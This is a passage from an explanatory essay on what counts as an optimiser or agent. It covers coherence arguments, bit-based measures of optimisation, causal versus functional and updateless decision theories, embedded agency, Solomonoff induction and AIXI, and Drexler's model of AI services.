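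Gustafsson proposes a less severe restriction, under which we may treat outcomes as different only where it is rational to care about the difference. Someone might prefer staying at home to visiting Rome, and visiting Rome to mountaineering, but prefer mountaineering to staying at home because it would be cowardly to stay at home when the alternative is mountaineering. We can remove the cycle by treating "staying at home" and "staying at home as a coward" as different outcomes. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz notes that many supposed violations of expected utility theory disappear in this way, for instance if winning $1,000 in a risky gamble counts as a different outcome from receiving $1,000 for certain. Gustafsson allows the distinction about cowardice, but not one based merely on what the alternative was. His restriction is useful for judging people but much harder to apply to an unfamiliar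 machine, since we would first have to decide what it is rational for the machine to care about.

Another reply is that training would eliminate preferences like the robot's. If developers reward an AI for later results, they will penalise it for wandering in circles and wasting energy. This is a good reason to expect many AI systems to care about outcomes, but it depends on how people build them, which is Shah's point. He agrees that nobody would deliberately build the twitching robot. He also expects an agent that maximises an explicitly represented utility function to be goal-directed most of the time, because a function must be fairly simple to be represented explicitly.

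Shah suggests that the robot might even be intelligent, because it could contain an excellent model of the world that never affects its movements. But if "broadly intelligent" means competent at many kinds of task, the robot isn't intelligent, because it would fail at all of them. Requiring competence therefore rules out most of Shah's strange agents, which the axioms allow.

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019) accepts Shah's reasoning as technically sound but objects that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, describes one such connection for agents that already care about something, if inconsistently. In her example, a creature is indifferent about buying a red ball at any price between 10 and 15 blue ones. If it will also sell at any of those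 prices, a trader can sell it a red ball for 15 and buy the ball back for 10. A creature that fixes this problem will probably settle on a price of about 12. It is unlikely to start wanting to ride a dolphin instead, although that would be just as coherent. By wasting less, it will also pursue its existing aims more effectively. This seems right, and it means that pressure towards coherence can turn weak goals into strong ones, but it doesn't explain where the first goals come from.

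### Coherence without steering, and steering without coherence

An agent that is indifferent between all outcomes satisfies all four axioms. It finds any lottery at least as good as any other, so its preferences are complete and transitive. Independence and continuity apply only when the agent prefers one lottery to another, so it cannot violate them. Its utility function gives every outcome the same number. Every possible outcome is therefore at least as good as the actual one, and the agent always scores 0 bits. An agent with strong preferences can also be powerless, because the axioms don't require knowledge or ability. A prisoner, for example, may have coherent plans for the world but no way to carry them out.

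A thermostat has the opposite combination. It steers a room towards 20 °C, but nothing in it determines how it would rank lotteries. If its utility falls by 1 for each degree of error, a certain 19 °C is as good as a coin toss between 18 °C and 20 °C. If utility falls with the square of the error, the certain 19 °C is better, because its utility is −1 and the coin toss averages −2. Both functions rank temperatures in the same order, and the thermostat behaves the same way under either.

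### Is an ordering enough?

Alex Altair concludes that optimisers and agents need different kinds of preference. In *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (2023), he defines optimisation as the movement of a system's state up an ordering, and says the ordering is "emphatically not a utility function". It need not be anyone's preference, so a ball rolling downhill counts as optimisation. He measures progress by subtracting the bits of the starting state from those of the final state, so going from the top half of the ordering to the top eighth is worth 2 bits.

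Agents need more than an ordering of states because they have to choose between actions with uncertain results. In the discussion under *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, Altair ranks five states from A, the worst, to E, the best. One action has a 30% chance of leading to B and a 70% chance of leading to D. Another has a 40% chance of leading to A and a 60% chance of leading to E. If the utilities of A to E are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, both actions have an expected utility of 2.4. The second action is better if E has a utility of 5, and worse if A has a utility of −1 instead. The ordering is the same in all three cases, so it can't settle the choice. According to Altair, gradient descent and natural selection never have to make such a choice, because gradient descent follows the slope and selection acts on whatever mutations occur.

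One participant objected that an agent could choose without comparing the lotteries, for example by picking an action at random. Another suggested that even a ball might have something like a utility function. If it gets stuck in a large hole twice as often as in a medium one and ten times as often as in a small one, those frequencies could serve as weights. The same participant recognised that this would be circular, because we would derive the ball's goal from its behaviour and then use that goal to measure how well it had done.

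Gaps in preferences also cause trouble for Altair's measure, because he requires that any two states be comparable. Suppose someone is equally likely by default to get nothing, the egg, the egg with a dollar, or the album, and gets the album. If we count only the album as at least as good as itself, they score 2 bits. If we also count both versions of the egg, because neither is worse than the album, they score 0.42 bits.

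*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) argues that an ordering is also not enough to compare optimisers whose results are uncertain. For instance, one machine might produce the best of four outcomes half the time and the third-best otherwise, while another always produces the second-best. We can't tell from the ordering alone which is the stronger optimiser. If we convert ranks into bits, and the four outcomes are equally likely by default, the first machine averages 1.21 bits and the second scores 1. But averaging bits treats them as utilities. An owner who considers the third-best outcome a disaster would rightly choose the second machine, although it scores lower. *Order-theoretic optimization* also concedes that while an ordering shows whether a system is moving upwards, comparing how strongly two systems optimise usually takes a probability measure or even a utility function.

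Altair's distinction is still useful because it explains how a thermostat can optimise without having preferences over gambles. However, it doesn't provide a single scale for ranking thermostats and agents.

### Turning utilities into bits

A measure based on utilities ought to be more informative than one based on ranks. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives the example of achieving the second-best of three outcomes. This should count for more if the outcome is almost as good as the best than if it is hardly better than the worst, but Yudkowsky's formula gives the same score in both cases.

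The difficulty is that utilities have no fixed scale or zero point. Suppose that four outcomes are equally likely by default, with utilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the best one occurs. Its utility exceeds the default average of 1.5 by 1.5. If we double all the utilities, the difference becomes 3, although the agent's preferences haven't changed. If we divide instead of subtracting, the best outcome is worth twice the average, which we might call 1 bit, and doubling the utilities doesn't affect this. But if we add 10 to each utility, the ratio becomes 13 to 11.5, or 0.18 bits.

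Measuring every utility from the worst outcome fixes the zero point, but it lets impossible outcomes change the score. Suppose we add a catastrophe with a utility of −97 and a probability of zero to the list of outcomes. Measured from the catastrophe, the best outcome has a utility of 100 and the default average is 98.5. The score shrinks from 1 bit to 0.02 because nearly all the utility now comes from avoiding an outcome that had no chance of happening.

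The measure proposed in *Towards Measures of Optimisation* also counts from the worst outcome, but it uses the share of expected utility under the default that comes from outcomes at least as good as the actual one. Before we add the catastrophe, the best outcome contributes 3 of the 6 units, which gives 1 bit. Although the catastrophe cannot occur, adding it raises the score to 1.98 bits, because the best outcome now contributes 100 of 394 units. This is close to the 2 bits that Yudkowsky's formula gives. The post states that adding a terrible outcome can make the score arbitrarily low, which is the opposite of the effect in this example.

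### Utility as description length

Wentworth takes another approach in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021). To optimise a system, on this view, is to reduce the number of bits needed to describe its state in a particular code. The code gives short descriptions to outcomes that a chosen model considers likely. If the number of outcomes is finite, we can turn any utility function into such a model:

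P(outcome) = 2^u(outcome) / (sum of 2^u over all outcomes)

An efficient code uses −log₂ P bits for each outcome, so

description length = log₂(sum of 2^u over all outcomes) − u(outcome)

The first term on the right is the same for every outcome, so each extra unit of utility shortens the description by one bit, and maximising expected utility is the same as minimising expected description length. With three outcomes whose utilities are 0, 1 and 2, the sum is 1 + 2 + 4 = 7, and the descriptions take 2.81, 1.81 and 0.81 bits.

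The equivalence is exact, but it does not measure how much optimisation has occurred. If we double the utilities to 0, 2 and 4, the descriptions take 4.39, 2.39 and 0.39 bits. Going from the worst outcome to the best now saves 4 bits instead of 2, although the agent would make all the same choices. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* observes that the bits saved are just the original units of utility, renamed.

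The equivalence also doesn't help us find out what a system is optimising for, because we need a utility function before we can construct the code. We can use Shah's function for the twitching robot. If the robot's utility is the number of its first three twitches that match the sequence left, right, left, the sum is 27, and describing what it did takes 1.75 bits, while describing the exact opposite takes 4.75.

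## Agents that follow causal, timeless and updateless decision theory

To apply the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, an agent must know how likely each outcome is given each action, which depends on what it thinks its choice can affect. Decision theorists disagree about what a choice can affect, so two agents with the same preferences and information can make opposite choices. If one of them regularly ends up richer, it might seem to be the more powerful optimiser.

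### Could, would and should

In 2009 the researcher Anna Salamon described a type of agent using the words "could", "would" and "should". The agent lists the actions it could take, estimates the payoff each would bring, and takes the one with the highest estimate, which is the one it should take. People choose a dessert this way when they recall what is in the fridge, imagine how each thing would taste and pick the best. Such an agent is an optimiser by Hubinger and colleagues' definition, since it generates options and scores them. Salamon excluded rivers, thermostats and evolution, which also change the world, because they have no explicit list of alternatives.

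Some readers objected that anything fits this description. A planet "could" move differently if other bodies had different masses, and it "should" follow its orbit, which it does. Others answered that we have to look inside the system. A chess program's memory holds the positions it is considering, but nothing in a planet computes the results of alternative paths, so the planet's alternatives exist only in the observer's description. One sceptic then asked for a precise rule that would count a human brain but not a tree, and nobody produced one. The original objection is close to Shah's point about the twitching robot, and looking inside the system is a good enough answer for clear cases.

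The word "would" is more troublesome. A deterministic program with a given input will take one action, so the others on its list are impossible. To work out what would happen if it took one of them, it has to model the world with something changed. Causal, timeless and updateless decision theory (CDT, TDT and UDT) each change something different.

### What the agent imagines changing

Suppose two copies of a program play a prisoner's dilemma in separate rooms. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) uses payoffs of 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. A lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Both copies run the same code on the same input, so they will do the same thing.

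A CDT agent imagines changing only its own act and whatever that act causes. Its act doesn't affect the other copy's choice, so the agent assigns a fixed probability p to the other copy cooperating. Cooperating is then worth 2p and defecting is worth 2p + 1. Defecting is worth more whatever p is, so both copies defect and each gets 1.

A TDT agent considers what would happen if its computation produced a different output everywhere it runs. If the output were "cooperate", both copies would cooperate and the agent would get 2, whereas "defect" would get it 1, so it cooperates. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, compare the two copies to calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If one shows 7,336 as the sum of 6,288 and 1,048, we can be fairly sure the other will too, although neither affects the other.

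An agent could also take an intermediate approach and imagine changing its own circuits. It would then account for anyone who had scanned those circuits, but would still defect against a distant copy, because its circuits don't affect the copy's.

A UDT agent, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, also treats its choice as the output of a computation. But it chooses a whole policy, and it judges the policy by the probabilities it had before it observed anything. In symbols, the agents choose as follows:

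CDT: the act a with the highest E[U | do(act = a), observations]

TDT: the output a with the highest E[U | do(output = a), observations]

UDT: the policy π with the highest E[U | do(policy = π)]

E[U | …] is expected utility. "Do" means the agent changes the item in brackets in its model of the world, recalculates whatever depends on that item and leaves everything else unchanged. For CDT, "depends on" means "is caused by", and there are good methods for discovering causes. For TDT and UDT, it also includes logical dependence, like that between the calculators, and Yudkowsky and Soares admit they have no general method for working out what depends on what. Their functional decision theory (FDT) is a later member of the same family. Its formula doesn't condition on observations, which makes it closer to UDT than to TDT.

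### Newcomb's problem

The philosopher Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969. An agent sees a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box. It can take only the opaque box or take both. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she predicted that the agent would take only that one, and has otherwise left it empty. The average winnings are:

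one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

A CDT agent takes both boxes. The predictor has already left, so the agent treats the probability q that the opaque box is full as fixed. Taking only the opaque box is then worth $1,000,000q, and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever q is. A TDT agent reasons that the prediction depends on the same computation as its choice, so it takes only the opaque box, and a UDT agent does the same. One-boxers win more on average as long as the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%.

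### Counterfactual mugging

In counterfactual mugging, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, she asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, she gives the agent $10,000, but only if she predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. The coin lands tails, and the agent learns this at the same time as it learns the rules.

A policy of paying is worth ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950 on average. A policy of refusing is worth nothing.

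TDT and UDT agents choose differently here because they treat the news that the coin landed tails differently. A TDT agent rules out heads before comparing its options. It can accept that the predictor's forecast depends on its own computation, but the forecast only mattered for a prize it now knows it will not get. In every world it still considers possible, paying loses $100 and gains nothing, so it refuses. A CDT agent refuses for the same reason. A UDT agent judges its policy from before the toss, when heads was still possible, so it pays the $100.

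| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Average | Counterfactual mugging | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Takes both boxes | $11,000 | Refuses | $0 |
| TDT | Takes one box | $990,000 | Refuses | $0 |
| UDT | Takes one box | $990,000 | Pays | $4,950 |

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes an equivalent card game that makes handing over money for nothing look more sensible. A player gets a high or low card with equal probability and may show it to an opponent. The opponent then states the probability p that the card is high, and the player loses p² dollars. A player with a low card can show it and lose nothing. But if the opponent knows that the player always shows low cards, hiding a card reveals that it is high, and the player loses $1. This player loses 50 cents on average, while a player who never shows a card loses 25 cents every time. To keep a high card secret, the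 player must also hide low cards, even when showing them would be harmless, and a UDT agent does this.

### The argument for a ranking

These results suggest that CDT, TDT and UDT agents are optimisers of increasing power. In both problems the TDT agent does at least as well as the CDT agent, and the UDT agent at least as well as the TDT agent. Soares and Fallenstein also give a general reason to expect agents that choose policies to do better than agents that condition on what they observe. Agents that choose policies can choose to respond to each observation exactly as a conditioning agent would, and they can also choose policies that a conditioning agent can't copy.

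Yudkowsky's measure in bits does not straightforwardly support this ranking, because it scores an agent on the outcome that actually occurred. If the coin lands tails, the UDT agent gets the worst outcome in the game and scores 0 bits. If the default is an agent equally likely to be a payer or a refuser, the CDT agent, which keeps its $100, scores 0.42 bits on tails. On heads, the UDT agent scores 2 bits and the CDT agent again scores 0.42, so the UDT agent is ahead on average over both results. But taking that average means judging the agents from before the toss, which is how a UDT agent is meant to judge itself. Someone who thinks that only the actual situation matters has no reason to accept the average as a measure of power.

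### Does Newcomb's predictor reward irrationality?

Causal decision theorists accept that one-boxers end up richer but deny that they choose better. On their view, the predictor gives one-boxers better options, and one-boxers then choose badly among them. A typical one-boxer takes $1,000,000 when $1,001,000 was available, while a typical two-boxer takes $1,000 when the alternative was nothing.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the predictor cares only about what people will do, not how they reason. They contrast her with a predictor who rewards people for following "alphabetical decision theory", which always takes the action whose name comes first in the alphabet. That would be unfair, because someone who chose the same action for a different reason would not get the reward. In Newcomb's problem, anyone who predictably takes one box gets the money.

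Causal theorists also compare one-boxing to giving up smoking in a world where smoking is harmless but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer. Giving up would be evidence that someone lacks the lesion, but it would not prevent cancer. Yudkowsky and Soares answer by imagining that a CDT agent can bind itself in advance. The agent would promise to take one box if it could do so before the prediction, but it would see no reason to promise not to smoke, so the two cases differ even by CDT's own reasoning. This is a good reply to the comparison, but it doesn't show that an agent who made no promise should take one box.

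In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) defends CDT by considering how the predictor works. A predictor that used statistical patterns in facts such as a person's age and grades could plausibly be accurate enough for one-boxers to win more on average, but Neal thinks it is clear that one should take both boxes in that case. Neal argues that near-perfect accuracy would require simulating the person's thoughts. If the simulation is conscious, someone choosing cannot tell whether they are the real participant or the simulated one. If they think each is equally likely, and they care about the real participant's winnings either way, then taking one box causes a gain of $1,000,000 half the time and a loss of $1,000 the other half, so a CDT agent takes one box.

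If Neal is right, CDT and TDT differ less in Newcomb's problem than they appear to in the table. Against a predictor who knows only the agent's age and grades, a TDT agent should presumably take both boxes too, because the prediction, like the lesion, doesn't depend on its reasoning. Against a predictor who runs a full simulation, both agents take one box. They differ only when the predictor models the agent's reasoning without creating anyone who might be the agent. This argument doesn't affect the dilemma with two copies, where Neal accepts that a CDT agent will defect.

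### Problems that penalise other theories

Problems in which UDT agents do badly are easy to invent. For example, a mind-reader might give $1,000,000 to anyone who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that no theory can do best in every problem. They claim only that FDT does at least as well as its rivals in "fair" problems, which they define as those where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on its behaviour in the problem at hand.

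They also admit that fairness is hard to define. Suppose someone punishes any agent that acts the same way as a copy of a particular FDT agent. The penalty depends only on what agents do, yet that FDT agent always loses and a CDT agent might not. We could try to compare the FDT agent's score with a CDT agent's score in the matching game, where the punishment is for acting like a copy of the CDT agent, but they have no general method for finding the matching game.

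Wolfgang Schwarz, who reviewed their paper for a journal, objects that this notion of fairness assumes what they are trying to prove. In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), he points out that a causal theorist will call Newcomb's problem unfair, since the outcome also depends on what is in the opaque box, which the agent can't affect.

Schwarz mainly objects that "doing better" has more than one meaning. Suppose you have done something that would ruin you if it came out, and a blackmailer wants $1 to keep quiet. The blackmailer is very good at predicting who will pay, but not perfect, and nobody will ever blackmail you again. An FDT agent refuses, because agents that refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz calls this insane, since you are already being blackmailed. CDT agents do far better among people who are blackmailed, and FDT agents do better only if we also count how rarely they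 are blackmailed.

An example from Yudkowsky and Soares shows how the two ways of counting differ. A blackmailer demands $1,000 and will otherwise release information that would cost the victim $1,000,000. Agents that pay always receive the demand and lose $1,000. If the blackmailer wrongly expects payment from 0.09% of the agents that refuse, refusers lose $900 on average. That is $100 less than agents that pay, but nine refusers in every 10,000 lose $1,000,000. If the error rate were above 0.1%, an FDT agent would pay.

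One defender of FDT argued under Schwarz's post that if the blackmailer never makes mistakes, an agent that refuses will never face the demand, so the case in which it is ruined cannot occur. If the blackmailer rarely makes mistakes, the case is rare too. Schwarz answered that he meant the blackmailer to be fallible. He agreed that selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population, but thought a better test was to compare how agents do on a wide range of problems, regardless of how they came to face them. He admitted that he couldn't prove this.

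Another defender argued that the person who receives the demand may exist only in the blackmailer's forecast, and that someone who refuses is probably such a hypothetical person. Schwarz replied that he is sure he is real and that no decision of his could make him hypothetical. His reply seems right unless the blackmailer runs a detailed simulation. In that case, by Neal's argument, a CDT agent would also have reason to refuse.

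In one of Schwarz's examples, someone is deciding whether to have children. They know that children would make their life miserable, but have reason to think that their father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, they would probably never have been born, and they would rather exist in misery than not at all. So an FDT agent has children and is miserable, while a CDT agent has none and is content. A defender of FDT objected that the example requires an endless line of ancestors who each made the same choice, so nobody could face it if every ancestor was certain to choose alike. But Schwarz had described only a likely connection between father and child, and he saw no statistical sense in which FDT agents do better in this case. This is probably his best case against the ranking, because nobody in it punishes agents for their theory.

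### Changing the preferences instead

Schwarz also points out that an engineer who wants cooperative agents doesn't need a new decision theory. Suppose each copy in the prisoner's dilemma values the other's payoff as much as its own. If the other cooperates, cooperating gives a total of 4 and defecting gives 3. If the other defects, cooperating gives 3 and defecting gives 2. Cooperating is better in either case, so two CDT agents with these values will cooperate. Similarly, a CDT agent that would rather be ruined than give in to a blackmailer will refuse to pay, and blackmailers who can predict this will leave it alone.

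So if we see an agent cooperate with its copy, we cannot tell whether it is a selfish TDT agent or a generous CDT agent. We also cannot predict what an agent will do in Newcomb's problem just from knowing that it wants money, since all the agents in the table want money. We need to know both its preferences and its decision theory, which Soares and Fallenstein together call the agent's "optimisation target".

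### An agent that rebuilds itself

The ranking also assumes that the CDT agent remains a CDT agent. Suppose it learns that someone will copy it tomorrow and make it play the prisoner's dilemma against the copy. If it rewrites itself today to cooperate, the rewrite causes both versions to cooperate, and it will get 2 instead of 1. By its own standard, it should therefore stop following CDT. After the copying, it would have no reason to rewrite itself, because a change to one version would no longer affect the other.

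More generally, Soares and Fallenstein argue that a CDT agent would rewrite itself to follow whatever plan looks best by its causal standard at that moment. The new agent would do well in every problem of this kind that begins after the rewrite, but not in those that have already begun. Suppose a blackmailer has already copied the agent's original code. The blackmailer has a computer virus that would cost the agent $150 million, and will release it only if confident that the agent would pay $100 million to stop it. The agent could still rewrite itself to refuse all such demands, and the blackmailer could foresee this by studying the original code. But a CDT agent believes it can't influence the blackmailer's forecast. If the virus is released anyway, refusing to pay would add $50 million to the agent's loss, so the agent might pay as much as $49 million to avoid the rewrite that would have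 protected it.

A CDT agent that can edit its own code may end up similar to a UDT agent, depending on when it can make the edits and who has already seen the code.

### The cost of choosing a policy

An agent choosing between two possible acts has two options to compare. If it might make any of 20 different observations and has two possible acts after each, there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, policies. With 30 observations there are more than a billion. The agent can often save work by considering each observation separately, but in the problems where UDT agents have an advantage, the agent's response to one observation affects what happens after another.

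UDT also needs a starting point from which the agent can foresee everything it might observe. Demski and Garrabrant think this may be impossible for a realistic agent, which has to be able to think of new possibilities as it goes along. Its earlier self would not have known enough to choose a policy for them. So Soares and Fallenstein's argument that an agent choosing policies can always copy one that conditions on its observations is correct only if thinking takes no time or computing power. When these are limited, the agent choosing policies may still be comparing them after the other agent has acted.

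### A procedure or a standard

Yudkowsky and Soares note that we can read a decision theory's formula as a step-by-step procedure, as advice, or as a constraint on which hypothetical outcomes an agent should use. An agent that follows the formula as a procedure is an optimiser by the internal-search definition. If the formula is only a standard, a system can meet it without searching, as a lookup table can satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.

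A device needs only two stored rules for the problems in the table, "If you see the boxes, take the opaque one" and "If someone asks for $100 after the coin lands tails, pay". It averages $990,000 and $4,950, the same as a UDT agent, and we can predict its behaviour equally well by saying that it conforms to UDT. But it considers no alternatives, just like the program that prints a stored square root. A CDT agent might search carefully through its options and still end up with less money.

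Salamon made a similar point about designing agents. A designer with unlimited computing power could work out the best policy in advance and store it, so building an agent that considers alternatives is useful only when resources are limited. An agent playing chess knows which move it has to answer, so it can spend all its effort on that position, whereas the designer would have had to prepare for every possible one.

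A decision theory specifies which choices count as best, so it is not itself an optimiser. A system can follow it by searching, by using stored rules or by accident.

### When the agent is part of the world

So far, we have assumed that the agent has a list of options and can work out what each would lead to. Demski and Garrabrant argue that we do not know how an agent could work this out if it is part of the world it reasons about. They contrast such an agent with someone playing a video game. The player is outside the game, which is a function from button presses to pictures, so choosing the best button is a well-defined task. An agent inside the world has no such function, because its own decision is one more fact about that world and it will take only one of its options.

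If the agent knows its own code well enough to be certain that it will not take an action, it assigns that action probability zero. The probability of a result given that action is then 0/0, which is undefined.

An agent that relies on logical proof can get into worse trouble. Suppose it can take a $5 note or a $10 note. It first searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the five I get x, and if I take the ten I get y". If it finds one in which x is larger than y, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten. Now consider this statement:

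P: "If I take the five I get $5, and if I take the ten I get $0."

Suppose there is a proof of P. If the agent searches for long enough, it will find the proof and take the $5. The first half of P is then true. The second half is also true, because the agent doesn't take the $10, and in ordinary logic an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false. So a proof of P would make P true, and the agent can prove this. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this can also prove P itself, so there is a proof of P. The agent finds it and takes the $5, even though its only aim is to get as much money as possible. More time to think does not help, because the agent makes this mistake only when it has enough time to find the proof.

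One remedy is to make the agent choose at random now and then, so that it gets real experience of every option. This can teach it the wrong lesson, because an unpredictable act can have different results from the same act done out of habit. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone applying to be a security guard, with an interviewer who is an excellent judge of character. The interviewer might not predict a random theft, so stealing would look profitable. But an applicant who was disposed to steal would not get the job.

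The difficulty also affects AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every computable environment and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward, but it is not computable, so it can't be part of any environment it considers. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) precisely define the supposed failures of AIXI as an embedded agent and prove that they occur. They concentrate on a variant that predicts its own actions together with its observations.

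TDT and UDT seem especially exposed to this problem, because they require an agent to imagine a fixed computation giving an output it doesn't give. Schwarz objects that this is like imagining that false arithmetic is true, and anything follows from a mathematical falsehood. Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, thinks the objection can be met, although he favours CDT. Most people don't know what algorithm they use to decide, so they can consistently suppose that their algorithm, whichever it is, outputs the decision to take one box, and ask what would happen. The difficulty arises only for an agent that is certain which algorithm it runs, such as a program that can read its own code. Kocurek argues that even this agent can reinterpret the words in which it states the impossible supposition and keep its probabilities consistent. He accepts that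 this is not yet a complete theory.

### When power can be compared

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, argues that nobody can rank decision theories without first saying how to measure their performance. He measures a theory by the average result if a policy-maker could get everyone in a population to follow it. In Newcomb's problem, the result depends on how much the change of theory would alter the predictions. If the predictor looks only at age, sex and education, the predictions stay the same and a population of two-boxers gets $1,000 more per person. If the predictor can also detect signs of how people reason, such as eye movements or brain activity, a population of one-boxers may do better. This happens if the change raises the chance of a full box by more than $1,000/$1,000,000, or 0.1 percentage points.

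The choice of problems matters just as much. Suppose the test consists of one counterfactual mugging and a prize of $5,000 for any agent that does not follow UDT. A CDT agent averages $50 more than a UDT agent. If we remove the prize, the UDT agent is $4,950 ahead. We can get either ranking unless we agree on the set of problems and the probability of each. The agents must also have the same preferences, since a generous CDT agent can do as well as a selfish TDT agent when each plays against its own copy. They must have the same computing budget too, because a theory that gives the best answer in principle may give none in the time available.

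With all of these fixed, we can rank agents by their average results. But a CDT agent scores lower in Newcomb's problem even though it finds the option that ranks highest under its theory, which is to take both boxes. A faster computer would speed up this choice but not change it. A weak chess program, by contrast, scores low because it fails to find moves that are better by its own standard.

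## Systems that only predict or classify

A system that only makes forecasts or labels things has nothing to choose, so it may be the best counterexample to the claim that anything broadly intelligent is an optimiser. A question on LessWrong, *What is the connection between the concepts of intelligence and optimization?*, gives the example of Solomonoff induction, an ideal predictor that contains excellent models of the world but doesn't seem to push the world towards any particular state.

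### An ideal predictor

Ray Solomonoff's method from the 1960s predicts the next symbol in a sequence, such as a weather record written in 0s and 1s. It takes every computer program whose output begins with the symbols seen so far and gives each a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, where n is the program's length in bits. The probability that the next symbol is 1 is the share of the total weight held by programs that print 1 next.

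Suppose only two programs fit the record. One is 10 bits long and prints 0 next, and the other is 15 bits long and prints 1. The shorter program has 32 times the weight, so 0 gets a probability of 32/33, or 97%. If the next symbol turns out to be 1, the shorter program no longer fits the record and gets no weight.

*Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (Hutter, 2009) explains that Solomonoff's predictions rapidly approach the true probabilities whenever a computable process generates the sequence. The total extra error made while learning is also limited. Suppose we measure a forecaster's error on each prediction as −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability it gave to what then happened. If the true process has a 100-bit description, Solomonoff's predictor gives it a starting weight of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The predictor's total error will therefore be only about 100 bits more than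 that of a forecaster that knew the true probabilities from the start, however long the sequence is. No computer can run the method exactly, so people can only approximate it.

Solomonoff's predictor averages over all the programs that fit the data and never picks one, though the method resembles a search. *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011) contrasts it with methods that look for the single hypothesis that best explains the data. A version that used only the shortest program would be searching by Hubinger and colleagues' definition, but it would have no more influence on the weather than the averaging version would.

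### What AIXI adds

AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, uses the same weights. The difference is that its programs take actions as input and produce rewards as well as observations. At step k of a life of m steps, AIXI takes the action aₖ that achieves the first maximum in

max over aₖ Σ(oₖ, rₖ) … max over aₘ Σ(oₘ, rₘ) [(rₖ + … + rₘ) × Σ 2^(−length of q)]

Here o is an observation, r is a reward, and the last sum covers every program q that would respond to the actions with exactly those observations and rewards. AIXI weights each possible future by the programs that would produce it and multiplies that weight by the future's total reward. It then works backwards from the last step, averaging over the possible observations and rewards and choosing the best action at each step.

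A simpler decision shows how separate the two parts are. Suppose a forecast gives a 30% chance of rain, and an agent assigns a loss of 5 to getting wet and 1 to carrying an umbrella. Going without the umbrella has an expected loss of 1.5, so the agent should take it. If the loss from getting wet is only 2, the expected loss falls to 0.6, and the agent should leave the umbrella at home. The forecast is the same in both cases and doesn't determine the choice on its own. *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008) likewise describes AIXI as an optimal predictor extended to include the effects of actions, and the LessWrong question concludes that agency is "added separately".

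But adding it is harder than the formula suggests. Hutter reports that the convergence results for active agents are much weaker than those for predictors, and that nobody has found a convincing sense in which AIXI is optimal. A forecaster finds out whether it rained whatever the forecast was, but a doctor who gives a patient one treatment doesn't find out what another would have done. So an agent has to decide what to try as well as what to believe.

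Hutter also holds that most, and perhaps all, aspects of intelligence can be expressed as maximising some reward. Prediction can be, if the reward is the negative of the loss in bits. But this doesn't show that a predictor steers anything, because we can also describe the twitching robot as maximising a utility function.

### Recognising faces and providing services

Solomonoff's predictor is extremely general, but nobody can build it. Networks that recognise faces do exist, but they are limited as counterexamples because they can do only one thing. *The ground of optimization* uses the example of a feed-forward network, which passes the numbers representing a photograph once through a fixed series of layers. Flint considers this an AI system but not an optimising system. If someone overwrites the numbers halfway through, the later layers have no general tendency to restore them. Many photographs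 of one person do lead to the same name, which looks a little like a basin of attraction, but a photograph of somebody else should lead to a different name.

The network can still score on Yudkowsky's measure. It scores 10 bits if it picks the correct name from 1,024 and the default is a random guess. The network therefore hits a small target among its own outputs, but whoever connected it to the lock determines whether a door then opens.

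*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes how AI could be both practical and general without being a single agent. In Drexler's model, Comprehensive AI Services, general intelligence belongs to a whole collection of systems. Each system performs tasks of limited scope and duration, and some develop new services when people ask for them.

One of Drexler's examples is translation. A translator turns one text into another and is then finished. Knowledge of psychology, history and engineering would improve its work but wouldn't give it a reason to acquire money or to prevent people from switching it off. He supports this with Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that a superintelligence could have nearly any goal, including translating one sentence.

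Flint places optimising systems between Drexler's two main classes, as a smaller class than AI services but a larger one than goal-directed agents. The face recogniser is only an AI service, a tree is an optimising system but not a goal-directed agent, and a robot that moves a ball to a chosen place is a goal-directed agent. The classes aren't strictly nested, since a tree isn't an AI service. But the examples do distinguish steering the world from having a goal, which people often treat as the same.

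### Can a collection of services optimise?

Drexler argues that a group of rational agents need not maximise any single utility function, in answer to the objection that the services might together behave like one large optimiser. Suppose three services rank three possible sites for a hospital. One ranks them A, B, C by cost, another B, C, A by travel time, and the third C, A, B by flood risk. Each ranking is consistent, but two of the three place A above B, two place B above C, and two place C above A. If the group decided by majority vote, the dean could exploit it as he exploited the candidate.

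A collection of services need not have coherent preferences, but it could still steer the world. In Flint's example, a team of builders reliably produces a house even if each person does only one job. Separate services for inspecting walls, ordering bricks and making repairs could do the same if each inspection led to the necessary orders and repairs. A service that translates unrelated sentences has no such feedback.

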